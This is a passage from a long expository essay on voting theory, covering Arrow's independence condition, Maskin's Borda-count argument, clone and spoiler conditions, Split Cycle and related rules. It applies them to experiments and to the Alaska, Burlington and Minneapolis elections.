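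In Maskin's example, the 45% who rank x, z, y each give x two more points than y, and the 55% who rank y, x, z each give y one more point than x. Per 100 voters, x therefore wins by 90 − 55 = 35 points. When the 45% move z to the bottom, they each give x only one more point than y, and y wins by 10. The reversal doesn't depend on Borda's exact points. If a first place is worth 1 and a last place 0, x wins the first vote whenever a second place is worth more than 2/11, and y wins the second vote whenever it is worth less than 1.

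Delemazure and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by measuring what is lost by imposing the condition. They show that in several settings, knowing how people rank other candidates makes it easier to estimate whether x or y would give the group more total welfare.

Even if the inequality holds, it compares possible gaps for one voter, and using it to decide an election means adding up gaps across voters. The observer must then assume that a typical gap means as much for one person as for another, which is the kind of comparison Arrow rejected. Some people also think mild and strong preferences should count the same in an election, as they do in a two-way vote. Maskin allows for this view, but points out that Arrow's framework also covers choices between economic policies, where the strength of preferences is central.

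### When candidates choose to run

Maskin's derivation assumes that z is no more likely to resemble x than to resemble y. He defends this by imagining a society that chooses its voting rule long before using it, when nobody knows who the candidates will be. Even if z later turns out to resemble x, it could just as easily have resembled y.

In real elections, candidates decide whether to run and parties decide whom to nominate. Suppose y leads x by 55 to 45, and x's party adds z, a slightly less popular copy of x. The party's supporters rank x, z, y, and everyone else ranks y, x, z. These are the ballots in the first row of Maskin's example, so x wins the Borda count by 245 to 210. The 45% put z in the middle because z resembles x, not because they care strongly about the difference between x and y. They might value x at 10, z at 9 and y at 8, while the 55% value y at 10, x at 2 and z at 1.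 The 45% would then prefer x to y by a total of 45 × 2 = 90, and the 55% would prefer y to x by a total of 55 × 8 = 440. An observer who inferred strength of preference from the rankings would be wrong about which group cares more.

The other party can respond by adding w, a copy of y. The 45% then rank x, z, y, w, and the 55% rank y, w, x, z. Now y wins by 310 to 290. If x's party adds a second copy of x, which every voter ranks just below the first, x leads again by 390 to 365. The Borda count therefore gives parties a reason to keep adding candidates.

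Maskin's defence is still correct about averages. If z is as likely to be a copy of y as of x, the inequality holds on average across the elections the observer might face. But voters in a particular election can see which candidate z copies, and the average doesn't make their result any fairer. Adopting the Borda count may also change who runs.

Deliberate copies are the extreme case, since candidates from the same party tend to resemble each other anyway. In the Scottish recounts, under one way of scoring blanks, Borda spoilers nearly always helped the candidate their own supporters preferred. The parties had no reason to nominate copies to exploit the Borda count, because they weren't competing under it.

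We can look for such resemblance in the ballots. If x's supporters and y's supporters both usually rank z right next to x, then z's position between x and y probably reflects its similarity to x and is poor evidence of a strong preference. If z's position varies independently of both x and y, Maskin's inference is more convincing.

### Consistent voters and envious ones

Other critics object that the condition throws away different information. *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, by the mathematician Donald Saari, argues that a rule that meets it can't use the fact that voters' preferences are consistent. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. By two to one, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three people who can't rank the candidates would produce the same head-to-head results if two of them preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the third had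 the opposite preference on every pair.

Pairwise majority can't distinguish these groups and returns the same cycle for both. That seems fitting for the second group, since most of its members have cyclic preferences. The Borda count can't score the second group, because the members with cyclic preferences have no first choice. For the first group, it gives a three-way tie at 6 points each. Saari concludes that groups wanting consistent results shouldn't use procedures that would work equally well for inconsistent voters.

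This explains well why pairwise comparisons lead to cycles, but it is a weaker objection to the condition. Someone who accepts Condorcet's complaint can agree that every voter is consistent and still deny that a voter's opinion of Jack bears on the choice between Peter and Paul. Saari's objection therefore needs something like Maskin's argument that a third candidate's position is evidence about the other two.

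The economist Marc Fleurbaey has objected that the condition excludes certain comparisons of fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob can either share a flat in which Ann gets the large room and Bob the small one (x), or rent two identical studios (y). Ann prefers x and Bob prefers y. In one version, Bob would rather have Ann's room than his own. In another, he thinks her room is too noisy and wouldn't swap. Bob envies Ann only in the first version, and this seems a reasonable point against x. To find out whether he envies her, we have to ask how he ranks x against a third option, in which they swap rooms. But Ann and Bob rank x and y the same way in both versions, so under the condition his answer can't affect the social ranking of x and y.

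This objection matters more for committees that divide rooms, money or work than for elections, where voters don't each receive a share that others might envy. The condition also doesn't rule out every concern with fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a rule can meet it and still favour taking from a rich person to help a poor one over doing the reverse. The condition limits the use of people's preferences about other options, but not the use of other facts about the two options being compared.

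### How people combine other people's rankings

We can also ask what people think is fair when they see a set of rankings and have to choose for the group. Todd Davies and three colleagues at Stanford gave people the rankings of a few imaginary voters and asked which alternative the group should choose. In one set of cases, three of five voters always preferred x to y:

| Rankings of the five voters | Borda winner | Most common answer |
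|---|---|---|
| Three x, y; two y, x | x | x, chosen by 34 of 35 people |
| Two x, y, z; two y, z, x; one z, x, y | y | y, chosen by 38 of 39 |
| Two x, z, y; one x, y, z; one z, y, x; one y, x, z | x | x, chosen by 41 of 44 |

The change from the top row to the middle row breaks menu consistency, and the change from the middle row to the bottom row breaks Arrow's condition. Different people answered in each row, but when the same people judged several cases, 84% broke menu consistency and 92% broke Arrow's condition. Most people also broke both conditions when Davies used the seven ballots from Kretz and Puppe's example.

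In another test, 59 people ranked six alternatives on behalf of a group in which 51% preferred M to P. That 51% put M third and P fourth, while the other 49% put P first and M last. All but 4 of the 59 people ranked P above M.

Ambuehl and Bernheim asked 405 students in Zurich to divide five online tasks among five workers after seeing how each worker ranked the possible assignments. The choices could affect real people, because one in four participants had a real group and nobody knew which decisions would count. Abstract symbols stood for the assignments, so participants couldn't favour the ones they liked themselves.

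The researchers matched each participant to the rule that best fitted 17 choices. About 60% fitted rules that give a second place more than half the value of a first place, so avoiding last places matters more than winning first places. The Borda count was one of the two most common individual rules. Fewer than 5% followed pairwise majority, and about 1% followed plurality.

Ambuehl and Bernheim then removed an option to test contraction consistency. In one case, three of the five workers ranked B, A, C, one ranked A, B, C, and one ranked A, C, B. Almost nobody chose C, so removing it should have made no difference:

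| What participants saw | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three options | 63% | 36.5% | 0.5% |
| C unavailable but still in the rankings | 57% | 43% | Not available |
| C missing from the rankings too | 1% | 99% | Not available |

Seeing that one worker ranked B last led most participants to choose A, although a majority of workers preferred B. When C's position was hidden, nearly all participants chose B. As long as they could see the full rankings, their choices were close to menu consistent, like those of a global Borda count. But they were using the workers' opinions of an option they couldn't choose, which Arrow's own wording of his condition forbids. Davies found somewhat more compliance with that version. When he told people that only certain options were available, most of them met the condition when the difference in Borda points was small.

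In *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes* (American Economic Review, 2026), a revised version of the study, Ambuehl and Bernheim conclude that people use ranks partly to infer how strongly others feel and partly because they care about the ranks themselves. Maskin's argument explains only the first reason. They also report that principles that make tactical voting difficult lead to outcomes people find unappealing. Meeting McLean's demand may therefore mean accepting results that most people would not choose for a group.

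### Whether these intuitions count

Davies thinks we shouldn't treat any principle as indispensable if a large majority of intelligent, fully informed people think the best decision in some situation would violate it. Arrow is badly placed to disagree, because he wrote in 1952, in a passage Davies quotes, that the essential argument for his condition was "its direct appeal to intuition". If the condition rests on intuition, then intuitions against it in particular cases are also evidence.

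Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the results. Davies got the same pattern from people attending the annual meeting of the Public Choice Society, an association of researchers who study collective decisions. But the way he presented the rankings did affect the answers. In one five-voter case, only 1 of 39 people chose x from the full rankings, but 55 of 100 chose it when he showed the same preferences as head-to-head lists, which drew attention to majorities rather than places. With four and seven voters, where the Borda differences were larger, people broke both conditions in either format. Ambuehl and Bernheim found much less variation across the three layouts they used.

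Intuitions about single cases also don't show what people would think on reflection. Someone may agree with Condorcet about Peter, Paul and Jack and still choose P over M for the group. To learn which view they hold more firmly, a researcher would have to show them the conflict and ask which answer they want to change. If most people gave up the general principle, Davies's argument would be much stronger.

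Applying these results to elections also requires caution. Participants judged rankings that nobody had an obvious reason to falsify, and Ambuehl and Bernheim picked the work assignments at random. Random selection makes Maskin's assumption of exchangeability reasonable, but it is much less reasonable when parties choose the candidates and voters know how the points will add up. The experiments are good evidence that people want strength of preference to count when sincere rankings reveal it. They don't show that people would accept a Borda result that a party had produced by nominating copies of its candidate.

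### Alaska, Burlington and Minneapolis

The intensity argument can excuse some reversals under the Borda count, but not those that instant runoff produced in Alaska and Burlington. By Maskin's reasoning, the Alaskans who ranked Palin between Begich and Peltola are the most likely to have a strong preference between those two, and they favoured Begich by almost six to one. In Burlington, the voters who ranked Wright between Montroll and Kiss favoured Montroll by about two to one.

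Begich and Montroll therefore both lost despite having the majority and the evidence of strong preferences on their side. In Alaska, we should discount the evidence of strong preferences, because Begich and Palin may have been close together in voters' minds as fellow Republicans. But this doesn't strengthen the case for Peltola, because Begich still has his majority if we ignore strength altogether.

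Begich and Montroll each had the fewest first choices among the final three candidates, so someone could still defend these results by saying that first choices matter most. That view is coherent, but few of the Zurich participants seem to have shared it. Only about 5% of them fitted any rule that eliminates the weakest option and then holds a runoff, and even fewer fitted plurality.

The Minneapolis result needs a different judgment. If the blanks on the ballots reflect real indifference, there was a majority cycle, and any winner would have faced the same complaint. Gordon's supporters would need another argument to show that the rule was at fault, for example that Worlobah had too few first choices or too small margins of victory to justify electing her.

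## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

If a recount shows that the voting rule caused a reversal, a different rule may prevent the next one, although Arrow's theorem implies that no acceptable ranked rule can prevent them all. Theorists have therefore looked for weaker independence conditions that a rule can always meet. They disagree about which part of Arrow's condition to keep, and different choices lead to quite different rules. If the voters caused the reversal, a new rule may not help, or may help only by changing voters' incentives when marking their ballots.

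### Counting the candidates in between

Maskin's modified condition applies to fewer cases than Arrow's. The group must order x and y the same way in two profiles if each voter orders them the same way in both and places the same number of other candidates between them. A rule may therefore change the group's order of x and y when a voter moves z out from between them, which Maskin treats as a sign of a weaker preference. It cannot change that order just because a voter moves z from below both to above both.

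This is enough to exclude plurality. In the Republican example, nobody ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump, whether Rubio's 25% put him first or last. So Kasich and Trump must finish in the same order in both cases, but under plurality they don't. Instant runoff fails for the same reason when the Rubio and Kasich groups swap sizes. The Borda count passes because the points a ballot adds to x's lead over y depend only on how many candidates are between them.

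Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets the modified condition together with six other requirements:

- The rule works for any rankings.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats all candidates alike.
- If some voters raise x relative to y, x doesn't fall relative to y in the group ranking, and a tie between them becomes a lead for x.
- If several districts, each counted alone, produce the same ranking without ties, the candidate at the top also wins when officials count all the ballots together (ranking consistency).
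- As votes shift gradually, x can't go from behind y to ahead of y without passing through a tie (continuity).

Part of the proof shows where Borda's points come from. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. If the collective ranking put x above y, equal treatment of the candidates would also put y above z and z above x, creating a cycle, so x and y must tie. Two thirds of the voters rank x directly above y, and one third rank y above x with z in between. Under the modified condition, nothing else can affect the order of x and y, so every profile with this split must produce a tie. One voter who ranks a candidate between x and y therefore balances two opposing voters who don't, as in the Borda count.

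Dropping a requirement lets in other rules:

| Requirement dropped | A rule that meets the others |
|---|---|
| Works for any rankings | Pairwise majority |
| Modified condition | Instant runoff |
| Equal treatment of voters | Borda count with more weight for some voters |
| Equal treatment of candidates | Borda count with a bonus for one candidate |
| Response to added support | Declaring everyone tied, whatever the ballots |
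| Ranking consistency | A rule by Gendler, for three candidates |

The last row is the most surprising, because ranking consistency looks harmless. The mathematician Gabriel Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules for three candidates that meet the modified condition, treat voters and candidates alike, and respond properly to added support, but are not the Borda count. Maskin prints the formula for one of them, which turns out to be a Borda count with uneven weights. Sort the ballots into those that rank A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B, and those that rank the candidates in one of the three opposite orders. A ballot's weight is 6 plus its own group's share of the vote. Here is a case in which this changes the winner:

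| Ballots | Ranking | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | A, C, B | 6.7 |
| 40 | B, A, C | 6.7 |
| 13 | A, B, C | 6.3 |
| 17 | B, C, A | 6.3 |

The ordinary Borda count elects B by 227 points to 226. With the weights, A wins by 1,491.8 to 1,490.1. The weighted rule violates ranking consistency because a ballot's weight depends on the other ballots in the same count. Two districts, each dominated by a different kind of ballot, can both rank A first. Combining them evens out the weights, and B can win.

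This loophole closes with four or more candidates. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proved that in this case, with a finite number of voters, the modified condition and equal treatment of voters and candidates leave only three rules that work for all rankings: the Borda count, the reversed Borda count, and declaring everyone tied. Requiring the group to follow unanimous preferences leaves only the ordinary Borda count. So anyone who requires the modified condition in elections this large also has to accept whatever results the Borda count gives.

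Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, object to the modified condition itself. Suppose four voters rank four candidates a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; c, d, a, b; and d, a, b, c. The profile is symmetrical, so all four candidates must tie. Now let the voters who rank c and d first switch to a, b, c, d. Three of the four voters then put a first, and a beats every rival by 3 to 1. But no voter has changed the order of a and b or the number of candidates between them, so under the modified condition a and b must still tie. The Borda count, which here gives 3 points for a first place and 0 for a last, does give them 9 points each. A defender can reply that the one voter who prefers b to a ranks two candidates between them and so may care a great deal. Whether that should offset three first places is an extreme case of the intensity question.

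### Copies of a candidate

Three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. Then B2 enters, and every voter ranks it directly below B, so three ballots are A, B, B2 and two are B, B2, A. The Borda count gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, so B now wins with 7 points to 6 for A and 2 for B2. Holliday and Pacuit use this case to show that the modified condition doesn't prevent spoilers in the ordinary sense. The Borda count satisfies that condition here because the two voters who prefer B now rank a candidate between B and A. A candidate like B2 is also the easiest kind for a party to supply.

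In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a condition for such cases called independence of clones. Two or more candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Removing one clone must not change whether a candidate outside the group wins, and if a clone was winning, one of the remaining clones must win. Plurality and the Borda count both violate this condition. Adding a clone can hurt a similar candidate under plurality by taking some of its first-place votes, but can help that candidate under the Borda count by lowering its rivals in voters' rankings.

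Instant runoff is independent of clones, because when one clone is eliminated, its ballots pass to the other. In *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) also list Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle, three rules based on head-to-head majorities, as meeting this condition. They interpret independence of clones as protection against strategic candidates, much as a strategyproof rule protects against strategic voters. They also study a stricter condition, which requires a rule to choose among groups of clones as if each group were one candidate, and then choose within the winning group. Most of the listed rules fail it, but one variant of Ranked Pairs passes.

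The clone condition is limited because it applies only to exact clones. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Split Cycle*, imagine ranked ballots for Florida in 2000 on which every Gore voter ranks Nader second and every Nader voter ranks Gore second. Bush is then never between them, so they are clones, and Bush's win under plurality violates the condition. But some real voters would have put Bush between Gore and Nader, and the condition no longer applies if even one ballot does so.

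In Burlington, some voters ranked Kiss between the other two of the last three candidates, some ranked Montroll there and some ranked Wright there, so no two of the three were clones. Instant runoff can therefore satisfy independence of clones and still let Wright's presence change the winner.

### Spoilers who are not clones

Holliday and Pacuit propose a condition for these cases, called immunity to spoilers. If a would win without b, and more voters prefer a to b than b to a, then b's entry must not make a third candidate win. The Burlington result violates this condition because Montroll wins without Wright and beats him head to head, yet Kiss wins when Wright runs. The Alaska result violates it in the same way, with Palin as the spoiler. The Borda count example also violates it, with B2 as the spoiler, because A beats B2 by 3 to 2.

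Majority cycles are the reason for requiring that a beat b. Suppose a beats c narrowly, b beats a by a larger margin, and c beats b by the largest margin. Holliday and Pacuit think c should win, because its only loss is the smallest of the three. Without b, a would win, so b's presence changes the winner from a to c. They accept this because the majority preference for b over a is a real reason to doubt that a should win.

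With three candidates, the condition excludes only reversals that a voting rule could have avoided. In a cycle, removing a loser changes the winner only if that loser beats the new winner head to head, so the condition never applies. The Minneapolis election therefore doesn't violate it. Gordon would have won without Arab, but Arab beats Gordon by 225 votes. If there is no cycle, one candidate beats both others, and electing anyone else violates the condition.

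A similar result holds for elections with more candidates. Wesley Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, proves that if a rule is immune to spoilers, follows the majority in two-way races and picks a single winner whenever no two margins are equal, it must elect any candidate who beats all others head to head. His proof removes one candidate at a time. If such a candidate wins without b in the race, b's entry can't make someone else win, because she also beats b.

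### Withdrawing a defeat

These conditions concern who wins, but Holliday and Pacuit also want to preserve part of Arrow's condition for pairs of candidates. They think he was wrong only about cycles. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b. A majority prefers a to b and there is no cycle, so it is reasonable to say that a defeats b. Now the voter who ranks b first moves c above a. Every ballot still has a and b in the same order, but the ballots form a perfect cycle, in which no candidate can defeat another. Holliday and Pacuit conclude that a no longer defeats b. They compare this to calling someone tall, which depends on who else is in the group.

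Their replacement, Coherent IIA, requires that if x defeats y, x still defeats y after any change that keeps each voter's order of x and y and only removes other candidates or shrinks the majorities in other pairs. Such changes can't create or strengthen a cycle. Adding a candidate can, so a defeat may disappear when C enters, but it can't reverse. If x defeats y in one profile, y never defeats x in another profile where each voter ranks the two as in the first.

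The Split Cycle rule meets this condition. It compares the candidates two at a time, as pairwise majority does, and then:

1. finds every majority cycle and marks the win with the smallest margin in each;
2. discards all the marked wins and counts the rest as defeats.

Under Split Cycle, every undefeated candidate wins, and there is always at least one. If every candidate were defeated, we could trace the defeats back from candidate to candidate until one repeated, which would give a cycle made entirely of defeats. That is impossible because Split Cycle discards the weakest win in every cycle.

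On the ballots where Trump's supporters put Rubio second, Kasich beats Trump by 20 points, Rubio beats Kasich by 30, and Trump beats Rubio by 50. These wins form a cycle, so Kasich's, the smallest, is discarded. The other two defeats remain, and Trump wins. In the original profile there is no cycle, and Kasich defeats both rivals. Coherent IIA holds because Trump does not defeat Kasich in either profile. The winner still changes from Kasich to Trump, although 60 of every 100 voters prefer Kasich to Trump in both. Kasich's supporters will see this as a reversal, even though Kasich has only lost his defeat of Trump and has not been defeated by him.

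Holliday and Pacuit prove that Split Cycle declares at least as many defeats as any other rule that meets Coherent IIA and five familiar requirements. For example, duplicating every ballot must not cancel a defeat, and adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings must change nothing. Split Cycle escapes Arrow's theorem by weakening independence and by not requiring the defeats to form a complete ranking, and they show that neither step alone would be enough.

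The cost is that Split Cycle may not settle the election. Suppose the six contests among four candidates end like this:

| Winner of the contest | Loser | Margin in votes |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | 100 |
| C | B | 300 |
| A | C | 500 |
| B | D | 700 |
| D | C | 900 |
| A | D | 1,100 |

B's win over A is the smallest in the cycle B, A, C, and C's win over B is the smallest in the cycle B, D, C. Once both wins are discarded, nobody defeats A or B, so the office needs a tiebreak.

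### A rule for four or five finalists

Alaska's general elections have four finalists, and some reformers want five. Holliday proposes a rule for elections like these that he thinks officials can explain to voters. The candidate with the most head-to-head wins is elected, and if several tie, the one with the smallest loss wins. In the table above, A and B have two wins each. A lost by 100 and B by 300, so A wins. Four candidates have only six head-to-head contests, so they can't all lose twice, and those tied for the most wins have at most one loss each.

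Holliday defends the rule with a principle he calls independence of irrelevant defeats. Under this principle, if A wins and then only the result between C and D changes, B must not become the winner. This is much weaker than Arrow's condition, and the Borda count also satisfies it.

Some plausible rules do not. One variant breaks ties by first looking for a candidate who beats all the others in the tie. Suppose A beats B and D but loses heavily to C, while B beats C and D but loses narrowly to A. If D beats C, then A and B tie with two wins each, and the variant elects A because A beats B. If C beats D instead, A, B and C tie with two wins each. None of them beats both of the others, so the variant elects B, who has the smallest loss. The contest between C and D therefore decides whether A or B wins under the variant, whereas Holliday's rule elects B both times.

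Holliday proves that, for up to four candidates, his is the only rule that satisfies five principles, including this one, whenever all the margins differ. He concedes that one of the five is less compelling than the rest. That principle excludes any candidate who loses to a rival if the rival also beats everyone the candidate beats, and by at least as large a margin, even if the candidate's losses are small.

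The rule violates independence of clones. Take the cycle in which Trump wins because his only loss, to Kasich, is the smallest, and add a copy of Kasich whom every voter ranks just below him. Kasich now beats Trump and the copy, Rubio beats Kasich and the copy, and Trump beats only Rubio. Kasich and Rubio have two wins each, and Kasich is elected because his loss is smaller. Split Cycle still elects Trump, because it discards the copy's win over Trump along with Kasich's. Copies can have this effect under Holliday's rule only if no candidate beats all the others. Among more than 300 American elections with ranked ballots and at least three candidates, Holliday knows of two in which no candidate beat all the others.

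| Rule | Modified condition | Independence of clones | Immunity to spoilers | One winner unless numbers tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No | No | Yes |
| Instant runoff | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Borda count | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Split Cycle | No | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Most wins, smallest loss | No | No | Yes | Yes |

For the reversals in Alaska and Burlington, the relevant column is immunity to spoilers. Either of the last two rules would have elected Begich in Alaska and Montroll in Burlington. The Borda count would have done the same on those ballots, but adopting it would encourage parties to nominate copies of their candidates. Since cycles are so rare, the choice between the last two rules matters less than moving to one of them. The result of a cycle like the one in Minneapolis would still be open to complaint under either rule. Both would elect Arab, who lost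 only to Worlobah, by 19 votes, so removing Gordon would make Worlobah the winner.

Someone who thinks the strength of voters' preferences should count, perhaps on a committee dividing up work, has a good reason to choose the Borda count, as long as the members can't add options to suit themselves.

### Tactical voters and ranked ballots

Ranked ballots are the obvious remedy when voters abandon a favourite who can't win. On the imaginary Florida ballots, instant runoff eliminates Nader first and Gore beats Bush by 3,009,741 to 2,912,790, so Nader's supporters lose nothing by ranking him first. Instant runoff protects voters less as their favourite grows stronger. In Alaska, Palin's supporters could have elected Begich only if some of them had ranked him first instead of her. Under a rule that elects the head-to-head winner, they could have ranked Palin first and Begich second, and their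 ballots would have counted in full for Begich against Peltola.

Holliday and Pacuit note that no reasonable rule removes every reason to vote tactically. Their more modest requirement is that voters should never make their favourite lose by turning up and ranking that candidate first. Split Cycle and instant runoff both meet it.

Rules based on head-to-head contests are open to a different tactic, in which voters rank a strong rival insincerely low. If Trump's supporters sincerely rank Kasich second, Kasich wins under Split Cycle and under Holliday's rule. If they rank Rubio second instead, they create the cycle that elects Trump. The same tactic elects Trump under a Borda count but not under an instant runoff. The better rule therefore depends partly on which tactic voters are more likely to use. Many people already desert a weak favourite under plurality, while ranking a strong rival insincerely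 low requires coordination and a good guess about a cycle. That favours the head-to-head rules in large elections, but it may not in a committee of seven people who know one another's views.

A ranked ballot also needs enough spaces. Minneapolis ballots had only three, so a voter whose choices were all eliminated early had no say between the finalists.

### When voters come and go, or change their minds

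If the supporters of a withdrawn candidate abstain, as many Ensemble voters told Elabe they would, only a change in who votes will help. Australia makes voting compulsory and requires voters to rank every candidate for its House of Representatives, which deals with both abstention and blank rankings. However, some of the added rankings will express no real preference, and a recount can't identify them.

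Changing the rule does just as little when a new candidate changes what voters prefer, as with the 12 Kasich supporters who moved to Trump. Overruling those voters would require telling good reasons for switching from bad ones, and ballots don't contain that information.

Changing how voters see the candidates is more promising. In Frederick and colleagues' experiments, decoys worked only when people could compare numbers, so an attraction effect would be most likely to appear in a voter guide that presents candidates as rows of scores. Publishers could describe the candidates' positions in words instead, though nobody has tested this in an election. Narrowing the field in a primary is less likely to help, because withdrawn candidates still influenced the next choice in Hedgcock and colleagues' experiments.

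### Keeping grades fixed

When voters grade the candidates and stretch their grades after one withdraws, the usual proposal is Balinski and Laraki's ballot, which uses words instead of numbers. Asking voters to judge each candidate as a president, and using the same words at every election, can help the words keep their meaning. The French experiments suggest keeping the scale unchanged, because adding a negative grade altered the results.

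Maskin doubts that anyone could check whether the words had kept their meaning. If a voter says she prefers x to y, we can offer her the choice and see which she takes. We have no similar test of whether she thinks x is "Good" or "Very Good". Economists can measure how much people value options by offering them lotteries, but those choices also reflect how people feel about risk, which has little to do with a candidate's merits.

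Verbal grades also leave some voters a reason to exaggerate in a two-way race, even when officials count medians. Committees have a simpler remedy, which is to vote only once. If a hiring panel has graded three applicants and one withdraws, it can keep its original grades for the other two, and their order by total or median won't change. Grading them again would give panel members a chance to rescale. An electorate facing a runoff weeks later can't reuse its grades unless the law makes the first ballot final.

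### Bringing preferences onto one line

Cycles are the one obstacle that no choice of rule removes, but they can't occur if voters' preferences are single-peaked, a condition the Scottish economist Duncan Black described in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line, such as left to right, so that every voter has a favourite point on it and likes candidates less the further they are from that point in either direction. Voters must agree on the line, but they can disagree completely about the best point.

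To see why this prevents cycles, take an odd number of voters and order them by where their favourites fall on the line. Let M be the middle voter's favourite. Against any candidate to M's left, M has the support of everyone whose favourite is M or further right, which is a majority. The same holds on the other side, so M beats everyone. If a losing candidate drops out, the others stay on the line and M still wins. Pairwise majority then meets Arrow's condition and produces a proper ranking, which is possible because the rule no longer has to handle every conceivable ranking.

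With three candidates, the preferences fit a line exactly when at least one candidate is last on nobody's ballot, and that candidate belongs in the middle. In Maskin's original profile nobody puts Kasich last, so the line runs from Trump through Kasich to Rubio. When Trump's supporters put Rubio second, each candidate is last for someone, so no line fits and the cycle appears.

Single-peaked preferences don't help a rule that ignores majorities. Plurality elects Trump in the original profile, and instant runoff elects him when the Rubio and Kasich groups swap sizes, even though the preferences fit the same line in both cases. The five ballots with B2 also fit a line, from A through B to B2, but the Borda count still elects B.

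In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether discussion can produce single-peaked preferences. They used Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. For each poll they found the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same ordering of the options. This share tended to rise after deliberation, with larger increases on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Agreement about the best policy did not generally increase, so the participants had not simply converged on one view.

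This evidence supports discussion as a remedy more strongly for citizens' assemblies and committees choosing among unfamiliar policies than for national elections, where the main issues are familiar and few voters spend days discussing them with strangers. The rankings also concerned policies, and people may find it easier to agree on how to order policies along a line than politicians, whom they also judge on character.

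The study also does not show whether discussion makes voters less responsive to a new candidate. A newcomer who campaigns on a neglected issue may persuade some voters to judge every candidate by it. Those voters may then no longer place the candidates along the same line as other voters do, and discussing the issue could spread this disagreement before resolving it.
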